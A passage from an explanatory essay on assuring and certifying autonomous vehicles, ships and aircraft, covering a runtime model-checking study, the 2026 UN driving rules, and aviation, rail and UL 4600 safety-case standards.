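The second study, *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026), runs this method on board. It tests the approach, called SAVE, on a simulated ship that sails among crewed vessels of two types, A and B. Each situation combines the number of nearby vessels of each type (none, low or high) with the shortest time to a collision (short or long), which gives 18 situations. The ship fails if it has too little time left to avoid a collision or if its distance from another vessel falls almost to zero.

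Before the voyage, engineers build the Markov chain from tests and improve the controllers until they meet the requirements. During the voyage, SAVE repeats a cycle:

1. It records which situation the ship is in and whether a failure has occurred.
2. It updates the probabilities in the chain.
3. It runs the model checker again. If a requirement no longer holds, it scores each situation by how far the failure probability exceeds the limit.
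4. It closes off the situation with the worst score, so that in the model the ship enters it and never leaves.
5. It recalculates, and closes off more situations until the requirements hold or it reaches a maximum, which was four in the experiments.

Closing off a situation corresponds to a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to bring the ship to a halt.

Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 variants in which random disturbances to the probabilities broke at least one requirement. The violation remained in all 20 with a fixed controller, while SAVE removed it in 14. The six failures all involved the requirement about near collisions.

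The requirements were very loose. The probability of having too little time to react within the next 50 situations had to be below 0.99, and the probability of a near collision had to be below 0.95. A ship with a 5 per cent chance of a near collision in every situation would meet the second requirement, because its chance over 50 situations would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Several variants exceeded the 0.95 limit by almost 0.05, so a near collision was practically certain in them. Reducing the probability to below 0.95 is an improvement, but such a ship would still be too dangerous to sail. The study shows that the cycle works as a calculation, but not that it can make a ship safe.

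Closing off a situation also lowers the failure probability by definition. In a chain with two situations, calm and crowded water, suppose the ship moves from calm to crowded water with probability 0.1 at each step. From crowded water it returns with probability 0.5 and has a near collision with probability 0.2. Starting in calm water, its chance of a near collision within 50 steps is 72 per cent. If SAVE closes off the crowded situation, the chance falls to zero, because no path leads from there to a failure. The model assumes that the crash stop works and that nothing hits the stationary ship. Vázquez and colleagues plan to add the manoeuvre in later work, with a more realistic simulation from an industrial partner.

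These disturbances are better described as unforeseen frequencies of foreseen events. The researchers call them conditions outside the ODD, such as vessels that travel faster than expected. In one sense they are, because the probabilities measured before the voyage no longer hold, and a fixed proof based on them would be worthless. But somebody listed the attributes, the situations and the two failures in advance, and only their frequencies change. If a container is floating just below the surface, the ship will record no type A vessels, no type B vessels and a long time to collision, and SAVE will classify the water as calm. The ship's ability to adapt to changed frequencies is useful, since traffic does change, but it is narrower than an ability to handle unforeseen situations.

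Learning the new frequencies also takes time. If the chance of a near collision in some situation rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the ship has to pass through that situation dozens of times to measure the change reliably, and about one pass in ten will be a near collision. The experiments changed the probabilities directly, so they don't show how long a real ship would take to detect the change.

### What the monitor has to measure

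Every design here depends on a signal that changes when something goes wrong. The most useful signals measure effects rather than causes, for the same reason that the braking proof makes an assumption about braking and not about road surfaces. Measuring effects is the closest these designs come to handling causes nobody foresaw, and it works only if the effect appears while there is still time to act.

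Many dangers have no early effect on anything the car measures. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones around a closed lane. They were on an approved road, their brakes were presumably working, and they may well have been a safe distance from other traffic. If the perception software didn't recognise the closure, a Simplex switch, a check on the car's motion and an ODD monitor would all have had nothing to react to. A novelty detector might not have helped either, since traffic cones are a familiar sight.

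A source independent of the camera could provide the missing signal. Road crews could put radio beacons on the cones, or the road authority could send each closure to the cars as it begins. Either would help only with closures, and only where the crew remembered to switch it on. If no sensor detects a pedestrian, the car may measure nothing unusual until it hits them.

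## What evidence do regulators accept?

A company that wants to run driverless taxis can offer a regulator a proof about its braking software, a completed grid of driving situations, and a record of test miles. None of these alone shows that the taxi is safe, so the regulator must decide which evidence to ask for and how much weight to give it. Road, aviation and rail authorities have decided this differently.

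### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides how much of it to make law.

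The binding version is due to take effect about 30 January 2027. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries that the regulation will count as adopted after six months, unless more than a fifth of them object, and will enter into force the same day. The agreement has 62 parties, so 13 would have to object, and every country that voted in June voted in favour. The date matches the January 2027 estimate from a UN official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly a month.

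The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within their ODD, including those that hand back to a driver at its edge. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes four main duties for the manufacturer:

- run a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for dealing with hazards from development until after the cars are in service
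- write a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show how far the simulator can be trusted
- monitor the cars in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and use them to revise the list of hazards

A safety case for the taxi might include the claim that it can stop for a pedestrian who steps out between parked vans. Smaller claims would support this one, covering how soon the sensors detect her, how quickly the software reacts and how hard the brakes work, each with its own evidence. The safety case also needs an argument that the smaller claims are together enough to support the main one. If all the brake measurements come from a dry track but the ODD includes wet streets, an assessor should notice the gap.

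The manufacturer must describe the geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic of the operational design domain (ODD). Authorities then audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. It need not cover every condition. A flooded road is clearly foreseeable, but it is harder to say whether a lorry with polished doors is.

An annex lists ways in which other road users may behave. In May 2026 the experts discussed whether to define animals as road users, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The annex already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The group postponed the question until July.

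Manufacturers can't test every scenario, and regulations can't list them all. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, published on a French government site, proposes that the scenarios chosen for testing should give confidence that testing every possible scenario would not have produced a significantly worse result. This aim is sensible, but a coverage score can't show that it has been met, because that depends on scenarios nobody has run.

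Formal proof does not seem to have a separate role in the draft regulation. Neither NHTSA's summary in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) nor Sidley's longer one mentions it. A manufacturer could presumably include the braking theorem in its safety case, but neither summary suggests that this would reduce the testing required.

### How careful is a careful driver?

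The draft requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but sets no numerical safety target. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what such a driver would do, without treating any single approach as better.

Whether an autonomous car passes can depend on which human driver it is compared with. Suppose a pedestrian steps out near some parked vans, 15 metres ahead of a driverless taxi travelling at 30 miles an hour on a dry street. The taxi reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and hits her at 13 miles an hour. A human driver who was travelling at the same speed and braked equally hard, but took 0.75 seconds to react, would hit her at 25 miles an hour, so the taxi is much safer than that driver. But if the human driver had slowed to 20 miles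 an hour because of the vans, the car would stop more than a metre short of her, even with the same 0.75-second reaction time.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule *n* ≈ 3/*p*, showing this by driving would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

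Without a numerical safety threshold, manufacturers have a great deal of control over how they are assessed. They choose the human driver used for comparison, write the safety argument and supply the evidence. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely less on strict tests and pass marks than on management, safety cases and monitoring.

The best argument against fixed tests is that manufacturers can prepare for them. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and to control their pollution properly only while it lasted. Similarly, a self-driving car tuned to twenty published scenarios might do badly in others. This is a good reason not to rely on fixed tests alone, but authorities could still publish a few minimum requirements, keep other tests secret and demand a safety case. China also seems to want firmer requirements. Its representative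 said the national version would add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Monitoring should catch what the safety case missed, but only after something has gone wrong on a public road. California's freeway ban came after such a failure. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the UN rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). The guidance on applying them was still a draft when experts prepared it for a September 2026 meeting (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

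### Aircraft software can swap tests for proofs

Developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA. It grades software by the harm a failure could cause, and the top grade, Level A, has 71 objectives. One is to show that the code meets its detailed requirements, which developers normally do with reviews and very many tests.

DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers meet some certification objectives by formal proof. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must also state and justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code, they must show that the compiler preserved it. If proofs replace the tests that would have measured code coverage, they must show by other means that the requirements are complete and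 that the program contains nothing the requirements don't explain. Developers must still run some tests on the real hardware.

Under these rules, the contract for the braking function could earn credit in place of many of the function's tests, and an engineer would have to justify choosing *b* = 6. Before the supplement came out, Airbus had already replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's software, as Moy, Ledinot and colleagues described in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013).

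Software that has been proved to meet its requirements can still be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down when one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, and kept doing so after the pilots had pulled it back up. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The software was doing what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its requirements could well have succeeded.

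DO-178C was never meant to catch this, because separate standards govern hazard analysis and system requirements. But the process under those standards failed too. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the fault, and proving more about the code could not have corrected that assumption.

### Learned software in aircraft

Much of DO-178C doesn't fit neural networks, because they have no detailed requirements for each part of their code. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has written a concept paper for such systems. Its second issue, from 2024, covers software that assists people or works in a team with them, but not yet software that acts without human oversight.

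Applicants must define the ODD and show that their training and test data are complete and representative of it. They must also show that the network will perform as well on new data as on the test data, and that small changes to its input don't cause large changes in its output. The coverage method that Stefani and colleagues tried on VerticalCAS is one attempt to meet the first requirement. Proof can help with the last, and EASA studied formal methods for that purpose with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023. The concept paper is guidance and is not legally binding. EASA began consulting on formal provisions in November 2025.

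Complete data is hard to achieve for a camera system that detects runways. The data may cover every specified condition for fog, sunlight and approach angle, yet include no runway with fresh black patches of tar. EASA addresses this partly by requiring monitoring in operation and partly by keeping a person involved, but a fully autonomous aircraft would remove the second safeguard.

### Railways come closest to demanding proof

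EN 50128, the long-standing European standard for railway control software, rates techniques for each safety level. It rates formal proof "highly recommended" at the two highest levels. Developers who leave out a technique with that rating must explain what they did instead. A successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.

The older standard also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in any safety-related software. That advice suited a line like Paris's line 14, where walls and platform doors keep people off the track. A driverless train on an open line has to detect people on the rails, probably with a camera and a neural network. Critics can fairly say that rail's strict rules work best where the problem was easiest to specify.

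Railways keep the signalling software and the camera separate. The signalling software can stay fully proved as long as the camera can increase braking but not reduce it. The camera then needs its own evidence, perhaps from the kind of statistical testing Wiesbrock describes. If the camera detected nothing, the train would be no more likely to hit another train, but it could still hit a person.

### An argument by any method

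UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, leaves the choice of method even more open than the UN rules do. A developer writes a safety case and may support it with proofs, simulations, road tests or anything else that an independent assessor finds adequate. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must deal with each or explain why it doesn't apply.

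Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the system is in service. Suppose the safety case claims that the taxi keeps the safe gap set by the RSS rule, which was 32.0 metres in the earlier example. The company could count how often the gap falls below this. Too many violations would disprove the claim even if the taxi had never hit anything.

People can still end up using a safety case to defend a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years.

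Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and reform them, and defenders of UL 4600 can cite its independent assessor and its lists. The assessor is the weaker safeguard, because the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser. The measurements look more useful than either, because a company can argue with an assessor for months but has more trouble explaining away a count of short gaps.

### Why proof has a smaller place on the road

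Railways control who enters the track, and aviation authorities control who enters much of the airspace and train the people who fly there, but anyone can walk into a street. Aircraft software also usually has a narrow job, such as holding an altitude, and a crew to judge whether that is still appropriate. The taxi's software has to make that judgement too, and much of it depends on perception that nobody can specify.

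Monitoring is also far more informative for cars than for aircraft. A fault that appears once in a million miles would appear about 50 times a quarter in Waymo's fleet. If an aircraft component fails once in 10⁹ hours and 10,000 aircraft carry it for ten hours a day, the fleet would take about 27 years on average to produce one failure. Aviation therefore has more to gain from evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for failures.

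European authorities approve a vehicle before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own, according to Sidley. A safety case can work under either system, and it was probably easier to agree on than a required method would have been.

These reasons explain why nobody demands a proof of the whole taxi, but they don't justify denying credit to proofs about the parts of the software that have clear rules. For example, engineers can state the rule that a car must stay still for a stopped school bus as exactly as they state many aircraft requirements. Road authorities could apply DO-333's conditions to the planner and rely on tests and monitoring for perception.

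### Certifying one layer at a time

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2021) proposes dividing an autonomous system into three layers, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

The lowest layer contains reactions, such as keeping the taxi in its lane or applying the brakes. Engineers can assess much of this layer with existing standards, control theory and tests. The middle layer applies explicit rules, such as traffic law, and is well suited to formal verification. The top layer contains principles for situations where the rules conflict or do not cover the case. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the road, the taxi may need to cross a solid white line, and it needs a principle for deciding when that is acceptable.

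Verifying each layer separately would let a manufacturer retrain the lane-keeping network without repeating every proof about traffic rules, provided the new network still meets the guarantees those proofs depend on. But accidents can involve more than one layer. Verified traffic rules would not have kept Waymo's cars off the closed slip roads in Phoenix, because the software had missed the signs. A regulator would therefore also need evidence for the contracts between the layers.

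Fisher and colleagues' approach would let a verifier check that the taxi's top layer ranks its principles correctly, for example by protecting life before property and property before obedience to road markings. Engineers can't supply that ranking, so regulators would first have to set and publish it, including for awkward cases such as how much risk a passenger may run so that an ambulance can get past.
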